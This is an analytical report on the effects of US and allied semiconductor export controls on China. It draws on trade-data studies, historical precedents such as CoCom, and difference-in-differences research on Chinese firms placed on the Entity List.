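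Under the roadmap, Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90nm to 32nm processes by 2020 and 30 percent of the equipment for 20nm to 14nm processes by 2025. CSIS calculates that Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, and cites a Bernstein estimate of 15 percent. Neither figure covers exactly the same equipment as the targets, but both suggest that Chinese toolmakers fell far short. Bernstein expected China to beat the roadmap's goals for chip design and manufacturing and perhaps to miss those for equipment and materials. Baselines built on Chinese plans are therefore more believable for chip manufacturing than for chipmaking equipment.

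### Solar panels and electric cars

In the CSIS report, Gregory Allen uses this history to answer a common criticism of the controls, that they caused China to try to replace foreign toolmakers. China had been trying to do so since at least 2006, when a national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received state investment in 2015. Its rival Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. That was before the Biden administration's controls but after the US added SMIC to the Entity List, so the payment is weaker evidence of what Beijing would have done without the controls.

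Allen then points to industries in which China displaced foreign companies even though the United States had imposed no export controls. It did not restrict equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Naura makes tools for both solar cells and chips. In electric cars, Tesla began a major expansion into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. More than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory now come from China, and the same suppliers serve its Chinese competitors. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees have reportedly moved to those competitors.

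Foreign toolmakers played a similar role in the chip industry until October 2022. They trained staff at advanced Chinese fabs, helped them solve production problems and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes. If the comparison holds, the estimated harm to China is larger for two reasons. First, some of the growth of Chinese toolmakers after the controls would have happened anyway, so the substitution effect is smaller than it looks. Second, Chinese companies lost training and technical help, which makes the denial effect larger.

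Allen accepts that chipmaking tools are much harder to copy than solar equipment, and names their greater complexity as the biggest difference between the two industries. ASML invested about €6 billion over 17 years to develop EUV, according to ITIF. In 2008 GAO counted more than 50 Chinese makers of chip equipment, but only two produced tools for advanced chips. SMIC was still testing those two companies' tools and did not use them for commercial production. China had no domestic supplier of lithography machines. In 2006, foreign companies received about 97 percent of what Chinese fabs spent on equipment.

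Customers in the two industries also face different risks. A fab that tries an unproven tool can lose yield on every wafer the tool processes, so fabs have a strong reason to keep buying the best foreign tools for as long as they can.

Allen also chose solar panels and electric cars knowing that China had succeeded in them. Beijing supported its chipmaking equipment industry for years while Chinese fabs could import most of what they wanted, but Chinese suppliers remained small. The comparison with solar panels and electric cars is good evidence that China would have kept trying without the controls, and it gives some reason to expect success with simpler tools. It provides very little evidence about how soon a Chinese company would have built a competitive lithography machine.

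### Earlier export controls

The closest precedent for the current controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, examines how well CoCom worked and what its record implies for China.

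CoCom's export controls leaked badly. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. American and West German companies helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets milling machines that made their submarine propellers quieter. Toshiba agreed only after it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment. Member governments also granted thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s.

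The article gives two estimates of delay. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, judged that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The estimates give very different leads for the 1970s, perhaps because they cover different products. Both came from a department that administered the controls and had an interest in showing that they mattered and needed tightening. Mountain also said only that the controls contributed to the lead, not that the Soviets would have caught up without them.

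The Soviet Union would probably have lagged even without CoCom's export controls. Its factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by adopting new technology, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies were using newer technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. It predicts that controls will work less well against China, whose companies have been far better at absorbing foreign technology. That argument is persuasive for solar cells and batteries. In chips, however, VerWey found a shortage of skilled engineers and a weak record of learning from foreign partners, so China's baseline for chips should lie between the Soviet case and those two industries.

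CoCom also blocked exports of advanced chip technology to China in the 1970s and 1980s, but VerWey notes that China could not have used the equipment then anyway. A control can have a denial effect on a country only once that country is able to use what it blocks. By 2018 SMIC could have made some use of an EUV machine, so the 1980s are a poor guide to the effect of the 2019 block.

In a more recent case, the US government barred Intel in 2015 from selling its Xeon server processors to several Chinese supercomputer centres. China's National University of Defense Technology got Xeons anyway. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Allen, who considers the ban completely ineffective at stopping indirect sales through shell companies. In June 2016 the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest in the world. A new processor takes years to design, so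 most of that work must have been under way before the ban, and TaihuLight belongs largely in the baseline. The case is also of limited use for judging controls on tools, because a shell company can buy and resell processors in bulk, whereas a lithography machine needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it.

### The range an estimator could defend

A careful estimator could defend any of three baselines for how long after TSMC SMIC would now be reaching a new node class.

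| Baseline | Assumption | Lag at launch in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | SMIC learns EUV from 2019 and returns to the lag it had at 65nm and 28nm | 2–3 years |
| Steady | SMIC keeps the lag it had at 14nm | 4–5 years |
| Slow | The lag goes on growing as it did between 65nm and 14nm | 6–7 years |

The fast baseline makes sense only in an estimate that removes the 2019 block on EUV. An estimate that removes only the October 2022 rules should use the steady or slow baseline, because SMIC would still have needed multi-patterning. The steady baseline requires the fewest assumptions. Parity with TSMC is not a defensible baseline, because neither SMIC's record nor its single EUV order supports it. The 13-year lag in the earlier table is an artefact of the starting date.

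The range is proportionally wider for toolmakers. Without the controls, Chinese suppliers might have reached the 30 percent share that the 2015 roadmap set as a target for 20nm to 14nm equipment. But their share of all equipment might equally have stayed below the 9.6 percent that CSIS calculates for 2023, because by then controls had been pushing Chinese fabs towards domestic tools for several years.

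Suppose that SMIC now reaches a node class five years after TSMC. The controls have then set SMIC back by two to three years relative to the fast baseline and by at most one year relative to the steady one. Relative to the slow baseline, they have shortened its lag by one to two years.

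## Trade data and the accounts of foreign suppliers

Customs records are the most direct evidence about China's access to foreign chips and tools. They show what entered the country each month, and the controls can have a denial effect only if they keep something out. Foreign suppliers' accounts provide evidence about the technological frontier against which China's gap is measured, because a supplier that loses Chinese sales may spend less on research and so advance the frontier more slowly.

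### Did the goods stop arriving?

In November 2022, the month after the broad US rules came out, China bought $349 million of American chipmaking equipment, nearly 50 percent less than a year earlier, according to the news site Executive Gov. Shipments from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also fell that month. But the pandemic boom in electronics had just ended, and demand for chips was falling worldwide. The South China Morning Post reports that China's chip imports fell 26.5 percent from a year earlier in the first two months of 2023, although the controls covered few of those chips.

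Economists use gravity models to separate the effect of the controls from these general movements. A gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them, which rises with distance. Economists now mostly replace those measurements with fixed effects, which are terms that account for whatever is constant about a pair of countries or common to a product in a given month. They attribute the remaining change to policy.

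Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, applies such a model to monthly exports of 672 machinery and electronics products from 36 countries between January 2018 and September 2023. In simplified form:

log of exports = effect × control + fixed effects + error

The control term is 1 when a targeted product type goes from the United States to China from October 2022 onwards, and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects account for how much of the product the United States usually sells to China, how much it is selling to everyone that month, how much China is buying from everyone, and the overall state of US–China trade. For chipmaking equipment, the estimated effect is −1.0. Since e^−1.0 is about 0.37, exports were about 63 percent lower than the model predicts they would have been without the October 2022 rules.

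*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 32 products in the chip supply chain from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares sales of restricted products to China with sales of the same products to other countries and with sales of unrestricted chip-related products to China. The table shows the estimated changes in exports to China. Hayakawa's figures measure the change from October 2022, while the other column combines up to four rounds of US rules, from June 2020 to November 2023.

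| Exports to China | Hayakawa | Bonnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | −64% (processors) | −22% to −36% |
| American equipment | −63% | No clear change |
| Dutch equipment | No clear change | +139% (whole EU) |
| Japanese equipment | No clear change | +65% |
| South Korean chips | −31% (memory) | No clear change |
| Taiwanese chips | No clear change | −26% |

Both studies find a large fall in American chip exports, but their estimates for American equipment differ. Part of the reason is that Hayakawa's model controls for China's total purchases each month, so it measures American sales relative to those of other exporters. If another country sells more to China, the estimate for American sales falls even when the sales themselves don't. Hayakawa added separate terms for Japan and the Netherlands to check for this, which hardly changed the result, but Singapore remained in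 the comparison group. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that Singapore's equipment exports to China rose by 94 percent. Their data also run almost a year longer than Hayakawa's and include a modest recovery in American sales. The 63 percent figure is therefore better evidence that American toolmakers lost market share to competitors in the first year than that China went without tools.

Customs data record the country a machine was shipped from rather than the company that made it. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research have been moving operations to Southeast Asia to serve customers abroad. In 2025 China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 percent to $2 billion, according to ThreatCluster's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Imports Surge Amid U.S. Export Controls*, a summary of news reports. Imports from Singapore rose by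 17 percent to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Some of that equipment probably came from American companies, so the fall in direct imports overstates China's loss of American technology.

Bonnet and colleagues find that equipment sales to China rose by 66 percent, averaged over all exporters except the United States. The increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year, which implies sales of roughly $17 billion a year before the controls. It is harder to tell how much of the increase the controls caused. If Beijing's industrial policy raised demand for the same tools at the same time, the estimate would count the extra sales as an effect of the controls. A stricter estimate, which allows for changes in China's demand for broad groups of products, puts the rise at 37 percent.

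The Korea Institute for International Economic Policy's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2024) reports that China's equipment imports fell 32.5 percent after October 2022. Imports from South Korea dropped substantially, while those from the Netherlands rose. Bonnet and colleagues, by contrast, find that China's total equipment imports increased. The most likely reason for the difference is timing. In Bonnet and colleagues' data, the increase in sales from other countries became clear only about eight months after new US rules, so an average over the first months would show a fall, while an average over two years would show a rise.

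KIEP's regional figures help to show whose imports fell. *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea* (2023) found severe import declines in Beijing, Shanghai, Anhui and Hubei, where Chinese firms dominate, and also in Shaanxi, Liaoning, Jiangsu and Fujian, where multinationals do. The distinction matters because when a Samsung fab in China postpones an order, China's imports fall even though no Chinese chipmaker has lost access to anything.

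### Restricted tools inside broad categories

These studies all have to use customs categories much broader than the controls. Most fab machinery shares one international code, which covers both the tools a Chinese fab cannot buy and the many it can. If restricted sales fall and unrestricted sales hold steady, the average change for the code will be smaller than the fall in restricted sales. Hayakawa expects this to bias the estimates towards zero.

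Bonnet and colleagues convert the fall in American chip exports into the export tax that would have reduced trade by the same amount. Assuming that each 1 percent of tax cuts exports by 5 percent, they get a tax of only 4 to 7 percent. Yet for a buyer of Nvidia's A100, the October 2022 rules amounted to a ban. The tax looks small because the calculation averages the A100 with ordinary chips that China could still buy freely.

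A control can even increase sales within a category. Hayakawa estimates that Taiwan's exports to China in the category that includes graphics processors rose by about 26 percent after the United States restricted the A100 and H100, although the statistical evidence is weak. Exports probably rose because Nvidia began selling the A800 and H800 in China.

More detailed data show the same pattern for tools. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi's *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* studies the Japanese rules of July 2023, which required individual licences to export 22 types of chipmaking equipment and one type of inspection equipment to about 160 countries, including China. It compares exports to China with exports to 42 countries for which licensing stayed easier. After the rules took effect, Japan's equipment exports to China were about 75 percent higher than the comparison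 predicts.

Chinese import records divide the same equipment into ten categories, and the economists found that imports rose in some and fell in others. Imports from Japan of physical vapour deposition machines, which lay down thin films, fell by about 65 percent. Imports of step-and-repeat aligners, a type of lithography machine, rose about fivefold. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were older models outside the controls, perhaps for making the power chips in electric cars. Japan's controls may therefore have stopped sales of some of the tools they listed while total sales rose. The data cannot show whether this happened, because even the ten categories mix restricted and unrestricted machines.

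### Stockpiling

The rush to buy equipment began in earnest in spring 2023. Japan announced its controls on 31 March and the Dutch government announced its own the same month, but neither set took effect until the summer or later. Hayakawa estimates that from April, Japanese equipment exports to China were about 80 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and Dutch exports nearly four times as high. The Dutch rules came into force in September, but ASML could keep shipping DUV machines until the end of the year. During those months, China's imports from the Netherlands in the main category of lithography machines were about six times what Hayakawa and colleagues' model predicts they would have been without the rules.

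In December 2023 China's total equipment imports were nearly double those of a year earlier. Growth slowed during 2024, but a US House committee put China's purchases of advanced tools that year at roughly $38 billion. The data firm ISI Markets reports that the Netherlands more than doubled its share of China's equipment imports after 2023. In 2025 the largest changes were in where the machines came from, as direct American sales fell and sales from Southeast Asia grew.

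Stockpiling can reverse the apparent effect of a control on imports. When Hayakawa treats all the months from October 2022 alike, Dutch equipment exports to China show no significant change. With a separate term for the stockpiling, they fall by 61 percent between October 2022 and March 2023 and then rise to about 49 percent above their level before October 2022. The 61 percent is uncertain because it is based on six months of sales of a few very expensive machines. Still, both the fall and the surge deserve attention, and the first estimate averages them together.

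Early purchases also delay the harm to production. Suppose a fab owns 100 machines and would normally add 10 a year. In year 2 it learns that a ban will start in year 3, so it buys 30 machines that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines bought, with the ban | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines owned, with the ban | 110 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
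| Machines owned, without the ban | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Shortfall caused by the ban | 0 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In year 3 the ban is fully in force, yet the fab has ten more machines than it would have had without the ban. An analyst who measured the fab's capacity then would conclude that the ban had increased it. The shortage appears only in year 5 and grows every year after, so an early estimate of the ban's effect is too small even with perfect data. The delay may be shorter in practice, because machines wear out and need parts and servicing, which are harder to stockpile than the machines themselves.

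But some of the $38 billion paid for equipment that China needed anyway, for the many new fabs it was building under plans that predated the broad controls. Only the machines bought early, as a stockpile, will hide the effect of a ban. If Chinese companies were mostly buying early, their purchases should drop well below the earlier trend once they have what they need. If they were mostly expanding, purchases should stay high for as long as foreign companies are allowed to sell to them.

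### Have the controls slowed the frontier?

The best evidence that the controls have cost American companies money comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the later version of *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. The economists collected the dates on which the US government added Chinese organisations to three restriction lists, including the Entity List, and used a database of business relationships to identify the American companies that had been supplying them. They then compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

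The study measured investors' reactions to 250 events between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. It used the abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual change in a supplier's share price and the change predicted by a standard model of the stock market. Over the twenty days after an announcement, the abnormal return averaged -2.5 percent, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. Suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to the comparison companies, and banks tightened lending to the suppliers.

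The $130 billion is a change in the companies' market value, which reflects all the profits investors expected in future. It does not measure lost annual revenue or cuts in research, and it covers suppliers of many products besides chips. The study found no significant fall in capital spending, which the economists take as a sign that the controls did not greatly change long-term investment opportunities.

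The losses came with a lasting retreat from China. Suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that suppliers did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries in the three years after a listing. The listed firms turned to new suppliers inside China, and their existing non-US suppliers not covered by the controls also earned more revenue.

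Some of the money that American companies lost therefore went to their foreign competitors. That shift matters to Washington, but less to an estimate of the technology gap, because the gap is measured against the best technology from any country. A sale that moves from Applied Materials to Tokyo Electron still pays for research by a leading toolmaker. The effect on the gap is larger if the sale moves to a Chinese toolmaker, because a leading company then loses research money to one that is trying to catch up.

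CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks directly at research spending and finds no substantial evidence of harm. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, read what executives at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks had told investors. He used those statements to sort the companies into three groups: those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 rules, and those unaffected. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after the controls.

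After the Huawei listing, both affected and unaffected companies increased research spending by about 30 percent. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at unaffected ones. After October 2022, affected companies increased research spending by 68 percent and unaffected ones by 27 percent. Schumacher found no case in which executives told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

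The October 2022 rules restricted AI chips and the tools for making them just before demand for AI chips took off, so the affected companies were also the ones with the most to gain from the boom. Schumacher offers this as one explanation for the 68 percent rise in their research spending, along with government subsidies, close ties to innovative customers and the companies' dominant market positions. Without the controls, spending might have risen by the same amount, or by 80 percent. The sample may also make the results look better than they should, because Schumacher used the index as it stood in September 2024, which would exclude any company that had done badly enough to drop out. The study is good evidence that research spending did not collapse, but weak evidence that the controls had no effect on it.

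CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost sales might matter more over a longer period if Chinese suppliers keep taking market share. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, argues that American companies' position relative to their competitors matters more than the sales they lose, and that the greater danger is foreign competitors supplying China in their place.

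ITIF's 2025 model estimates how much a complete decoupling from China would reduce the American chip industry's sales and, in turn, its research budgets. The result depends heavily on how the model assumes companies would respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in China, and always spends 20 percent of revenue on research. Losing China would cut its research spending from $20 billion to $14 billion. If other customers bought half of the chips that China could no longer buy, research spending would fall only to $17 billion. If the companies maintained their research budgets and accepted lower profits, it might not fall at all.

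Full decoupling has also not happened. Nvidia kept selling reduced versions of its processors in China for years, and foreign toolmakers sold more there after October 2022 than before. ITIF's result is a forecast of what a much harsher policy could do, not an estimate of the effect of the controls since 2018. It would be more relevant to a law that closed most of the Chinese market to American and allied companies.

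### From access to capability

Trade data support fairly firm conclusions about access. China lost access to many American chips it would otherwise have bought. Its total equipment imports did not fall for long, because companies in Europe, Japan and Singapore sold China more. The data are much less useful for determining what Chinese fabs can make as a result.

The value of imports is a poor measure of the mix of machines. China's equipment imports could nearly double in a year without including a single EUV machine, and for the most advanced chips, the lack of EUV may matter more than all the machines that did arrive. Import value can also rise because of prices. Hayakawa found that the surge from April 2023 came mainly from higher prices per machine, with no significant increase in the number of machines. Chinese fabs may have bought more capable equipment, or they may have paid more for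 the same equipment because they feared a shortage. Customs records also don't show which fab received a machine, how much of the time it runs, or what yield the fab gets from it. Production data are needed to determine how many immersion DUV machines China has and what they can print.

A fall in chip imports is even more ambiguous, because denial and substitution look the same in customs data. Bonnet and colleagues find that chip exports to China from countries other than the United States first rose by about 16 percent after new US rules, but were about 36 percent lower than expected by the tenth month. The fall could be a denial effect, since US rules also cover many chips made abroad, or a substitution effect, if Chinese buyers had switched to Chinese chips.

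## Statistical comparisons of restricted and unrestricted Chinese firms

When an American supplier stops selling to a Chinese company, the company can shrink, buy from someone else or try to develop a replacement. Trade data show what reached China but not which of these reactions dominates, so economists compare the accounts and patents of restricted companies with those of similar unrestricted ones. Their results conflict. Some studies find that American restrictions made Chinese companies do more research, and others find that the companies filed fewer patents.

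### How difference-in-differences works

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose the US adds one group of Chinese companies to the Entity List but not another. The table gives invented numbers for the patent applications each group files in a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies on the Entity List | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Other companies | 100 | 130 | +30 |

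A before-and-after comparison would credit the Entity List with 20 extra patents. Difference-in-differences uses the growth of the other companies to estimate how much the listed ones would have grown anyway:

effect of listing = change in listed group − change in other group = 20 − 30 = −10

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the restriction both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. If the listed companies would have added only 10 patents without the restriction, the true effect is +10, and the estimate of −10 has the wrong sign.

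Nobody can check that assumption directly. Economists look at whether the two groups moved together in the years before the restriction, and they often match each restricted company with unrestricted ones of similar size or with a similar patent record. Both steps make the assumption more plausible, but neither proves it. Two groups that grew at similar rates until 2018 could have diverged later even without the restriction, for example because demand for AI rose sharply and the listed companies sold more AI products.

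Companies also join the Entity List in different years, which causes a less obvious problem. Suppose listing reduces a company's patents by 10 in the first year and by 10 more in each year after that, and nothing else changes.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, listed in 2019 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Company B, listed in 2021 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The conventional regression partly uses A as a comparison for B. Between 2020 and 2021 both lose 10 patents, so that comparison suggests listing had no effect on B. The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed an estimator that avoids this by comparing the companies listed in a given year only with companies not on the list at the time, then averaging the results across years.

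### The 2007 China rule

The best comparison group comes from the 2007 rule on exports with military uses. Officials dropped 18 product codes from the draft, and the final rule restricted 59 others. From June 2007, American sellers needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put a restricted product to military use. Liu and colleagues followed about 10,400 Chinese importers of the restricted or dropped products until 2013.

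| Outcome for importers of restricted products | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Imports of those products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those products from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted products | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |

The importers lost most of their American supply, replaced only part of it from other countries, and did more research. They also filed about 42 percent more patents in fields unrelated to the restricted products, so their research went beyond copying what they could no longer buy. Private companies account for most of the response. Despite the extra research, the importers' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group.

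Two robustness checks produced mixed results. When the economists matched each importer of restricted products with a very similar company, the rise in patents persisted, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. When they used a version of synthetic control, R&D spending was still significantly higher, but total patents were not. They attributed the weaker results in the synthetic version to its much smaller sample. Patents related to the restricted products rose in both checks, so that is the most dependable of the research findings.

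The study found that Chinese companies that made the restricted products themselves and sold them to the affected importers increased their related patents by 361 percent. But these suppliers had started from about 0.02 related patents per company per year, so the increase amounts to roughly seven extra patents a year for every hundred suppliers. Their other patents and R&D spending did not change significantly.

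The supplier result also has a weakness in its data. Chinese tax records show who sold to whom only from 2014, so Liu and colleagues used the 2014 network to identify suppliers for the whole period from 2000. That network would include a company that developed a good replacement after 2007 and won customers with it, but it might omit one that tried and failed. The result therefore probably overstates the response.

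Even so, the study is good evidence that cutting off a foreign product can lead Chinese companies to do more research on it. It is less useful for predicting the effect of cutting off lithography machines. The 59 codes cover products such as jet engines, machine tools, lasers and telecoms equipment. They include instruments for testing semiconductor wafers, but no chips or lithography machines. The rule also applied only to military uses, and a few Chinese companies obtained standing permission to keep buying. A company that loses access to an American milling machine may be able to redesign a part or accept a less accurate machine. A fab that cannot buy EUV machines has fewer options, and a Chinese toolmaker would need to do much more work to develop a replacement.

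### Revenue, jobs and assets after listing

The Entity List is much closer to the current controls. Albertson and colleagues matched the Chinese companies on the list to a commercial database of company accounts for 2012 to 2024. Of 1,227 companies, 149 had enough data to study. They used the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator and found that listing reduced revenue by an average of 58 percent over the following five years. Employment fell by 33 percent, total assets by 36 percent and cash by 51 percent.

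The losses grew over time, with revenue 35 percent lower after one year and 82 percent lower after five. But only companies listed before 2020 have five years of later accounts, so part of the increase may be due to differences between those companies and the ones listed later.

The rule restricts what a company can buy, so it is a little surprising that it does so much damage to sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products made without American parts may be worse, that customers may see a listed company as risky, or that the company may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. These explanations have different consequences for the technology gap, because a company that cannot make its product has lost capability, at least for a while, whereas one that has lost nervous foreign customers may still be able to make everything it made before.

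The study found no clear effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which is the share of a company's assets financed by its owners rather than its lenders. These results are little evidence that companies can survive being listed, because the sample includes only companies that reported at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that closed quickly are missing. If the missing companies did worse than the rest, the estimates also understate the average loss.

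Albertson and colleagues also could not track whether listed companies set up new companies and moved business to them, which could make the losses look too large. After such a move, the listed company's accounts would show a fall in revenue even if the same engineers were still making the same product.

Industry-level results are more relevant to chips, although they rest on smaller samples. Revenue fell faster at electronics and computer companies than in other industries, and costs rose at electronics companies. Yet assets in these two industries did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues think that state support or easier access to Chinese finance may have protected them. If so, the Chinese government or its banks paid part of the cost of listing.

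### Did listed companies do more research or less?

The clearest evidence of harm to research comes from the World Bank. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 companies on the Entity List in a global patent database. They compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent. The fall was 14.0 percent when they gave more weight to patents that other inventors cited often within three years, so on this measure the quality of the companies' patents fell as well as the number.

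Those figures come from a conventional regression. The coefficient from the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator converts to a fall of about 24 percent in applications. The two methods weight companies differently, so the problem with listing dates may not explain the whole difference between their results. Both show a fall, but its size is quite uncertain.

The average combines opposite results for two groups of companies. Patent applications fell by roughly 19 percent among companies that had worked with American inventors before listing and rose by more than 50 percent among those that had not. The rise came mostly from companies filing patents in years when they might otherwise have filed none. When the comparison was limited to years with at least one application, the rise was no longer statistically significant, but the fall remained.

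Companies on the Entity List had fewer American co-inventors on their later patents. This suggests that the list did much of its damage to research by breaking up partnerships rather than by stopping shipments. Losing access to foreign knowledge is still a denial effect, but customs data would not show it.

Other studies find that listed companies did more research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that R&D intensity (research spending relative to company size) at publicly traded Chinese manufacturers rose by 16.58 percent in the year after the US listed them. They attribute the rise to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that both R&D and patent applications rose. The increase was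 concentrated in companies facing more competition and higher production costs.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in restricted companies' R&D spending. They studied publicly traded manufacturing and information technology companies, and matched restricted companies with unrestricted ones that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. Restricted companies' total assets fell by about 6 percent in the year they were restricted, but that result disappeared under the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator.

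| Study | Companies | Years | R&D | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Companies with at least three years of patenting | 2006–2021 | Not measured | Down 9.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Intensity up 16.58% | Little change, or down |
| Zhang and colleagues | Publicly traded companies | 2017–2022 | Up | Up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT companies | 2015–2022 | No clear change | Not measured |

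### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when research spending and patents are considered separately. Hu and colleagues found that companies spent more on research but that their innovation output rose little or not at all. That is compatible with the fall in patents that Cao and colleagues found. A company that has to redesign a product around a missing American part may spend a lot of money on a new version that is no better than the old one. Only the rise in patents that Zhang and colleagues report directly contradicts the World Bank result.

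R&D intensity is also an awkward measure because it rises when a company shrinks. Hayakawa and Yang point out that earlier studies often divided research spending by total assets. If research spending stays the same, a 6 percent fall in assets raises this ratio by about 6 percent, and a 36 percent fall, as in the sample used by Albertson and colleagues, raises it by 56 percent. But shrinking assets cannot fully explain the increase in R&D intensity. Hayakawa and Yang note that Hu and colleagues also found a positive effect on research spending itself, though without correcting for how US officials had chosen the companies.

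That choice matters because, in Hayakawa and Yang's data, companies with higher productivity and larger subsidies were more likely to be put on the Entity List. Such companies might well have increased their research faster than others even without being listed. Matching should reduce this problem. But Hayakawa and Yang found no significant effect on research even without matching, so something else must explain why their result differs from the earlier ones. They suggest the period studied or the way statistical uncertainty was calculated in the earlier studies.

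The samples differ too. Cao and colleagues included only companies with a record of patenting, and their result depends on companies with American co-inventors. A sample with fewer such companies could show a rise in patents even if every company reacted as the World Bank study describes. Studies of publicly traded companies leave out Huawei and overrepresent companies that can raise money easily when they lose a supplier.

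The effect may also change with time. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that export controls hurt innovation in the short term, partly because companies imported lower-quality products and had less money for research. In the long run, they found, the controls pushed companies to do more research of their own. This would fit the 2007 rule, where companies had six years to respond. It fits less well with Hu and colleagues' finding that research spending rose after one year.

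Finally, the Entity List restricts some companies more than others. US officials review some licence applications case by case and start from a presumption of denial for others. Hayakawa and Yang found that companies under case-by-case review built up their inventories, perhaps because they feared that the rules would tighten. Companies facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies. Across all listed companies, subsidies rose by about 23 percent, but only in the year of listing. Such an average combines companies that could still buy some American goods with companies that mostly could not.

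The evidence that listing hurt companies' finances is stronger than the evidence that it helped or hurt their research. The most plausible reading of the research results is that many listed companies maintained or increased research spending with state help, while those that had relied on American partners produced less research.

### Patents that cross the border

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied technology fields instead of companies. They looked for changes after January 2018 in monthly foreign patent applications, using data from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 narrow fields. Economists often treat these applications as a sign of knowledge moving between countries, because a company that applies for a patent abroad discloses its invention there and usually hopes to do business there.

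Overall, American applications in China fell by only about 5 percent, and Chinese applications in the United States hardly changed. The economists then used a machine-learning method to group the fields by how they had changed. In 11.8 percent of fields, American applications in China fell by about 48 percent. In 8.6 percent of fields, Chinese applications in the United States fell by about 36 percent. The study reports these falls as 66 and 45 percent, but those figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale.

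The falls are still large, but they need careful interpretation because the method selects the fields where applications fell. It was bound to find a fall if there were enough such fields, and it also found a group where applications rose. A comparison with other countries is more convincing. In the affected fields, American applications in China fell relative to those from other foreign countries, although estimates range from 12 to 90 percent depending on the statistical model.

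The study is weak evidence about the chip controls in particular. January 2018 is when the United States imposed tariffs on washing machines and solar products, more than a year before it added Huawei to the Entity List. Tariffs, investment restrictions and general mistrust could all have discouraged companies from filing. The industries where American applications suffered most included biomass energy and equipment for making electric cars, which the chip controls did not target. The study does show that an average across all fields can hide a sharp break in a few, and the same could be true of averages across companies.

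### From company results to the technology gap

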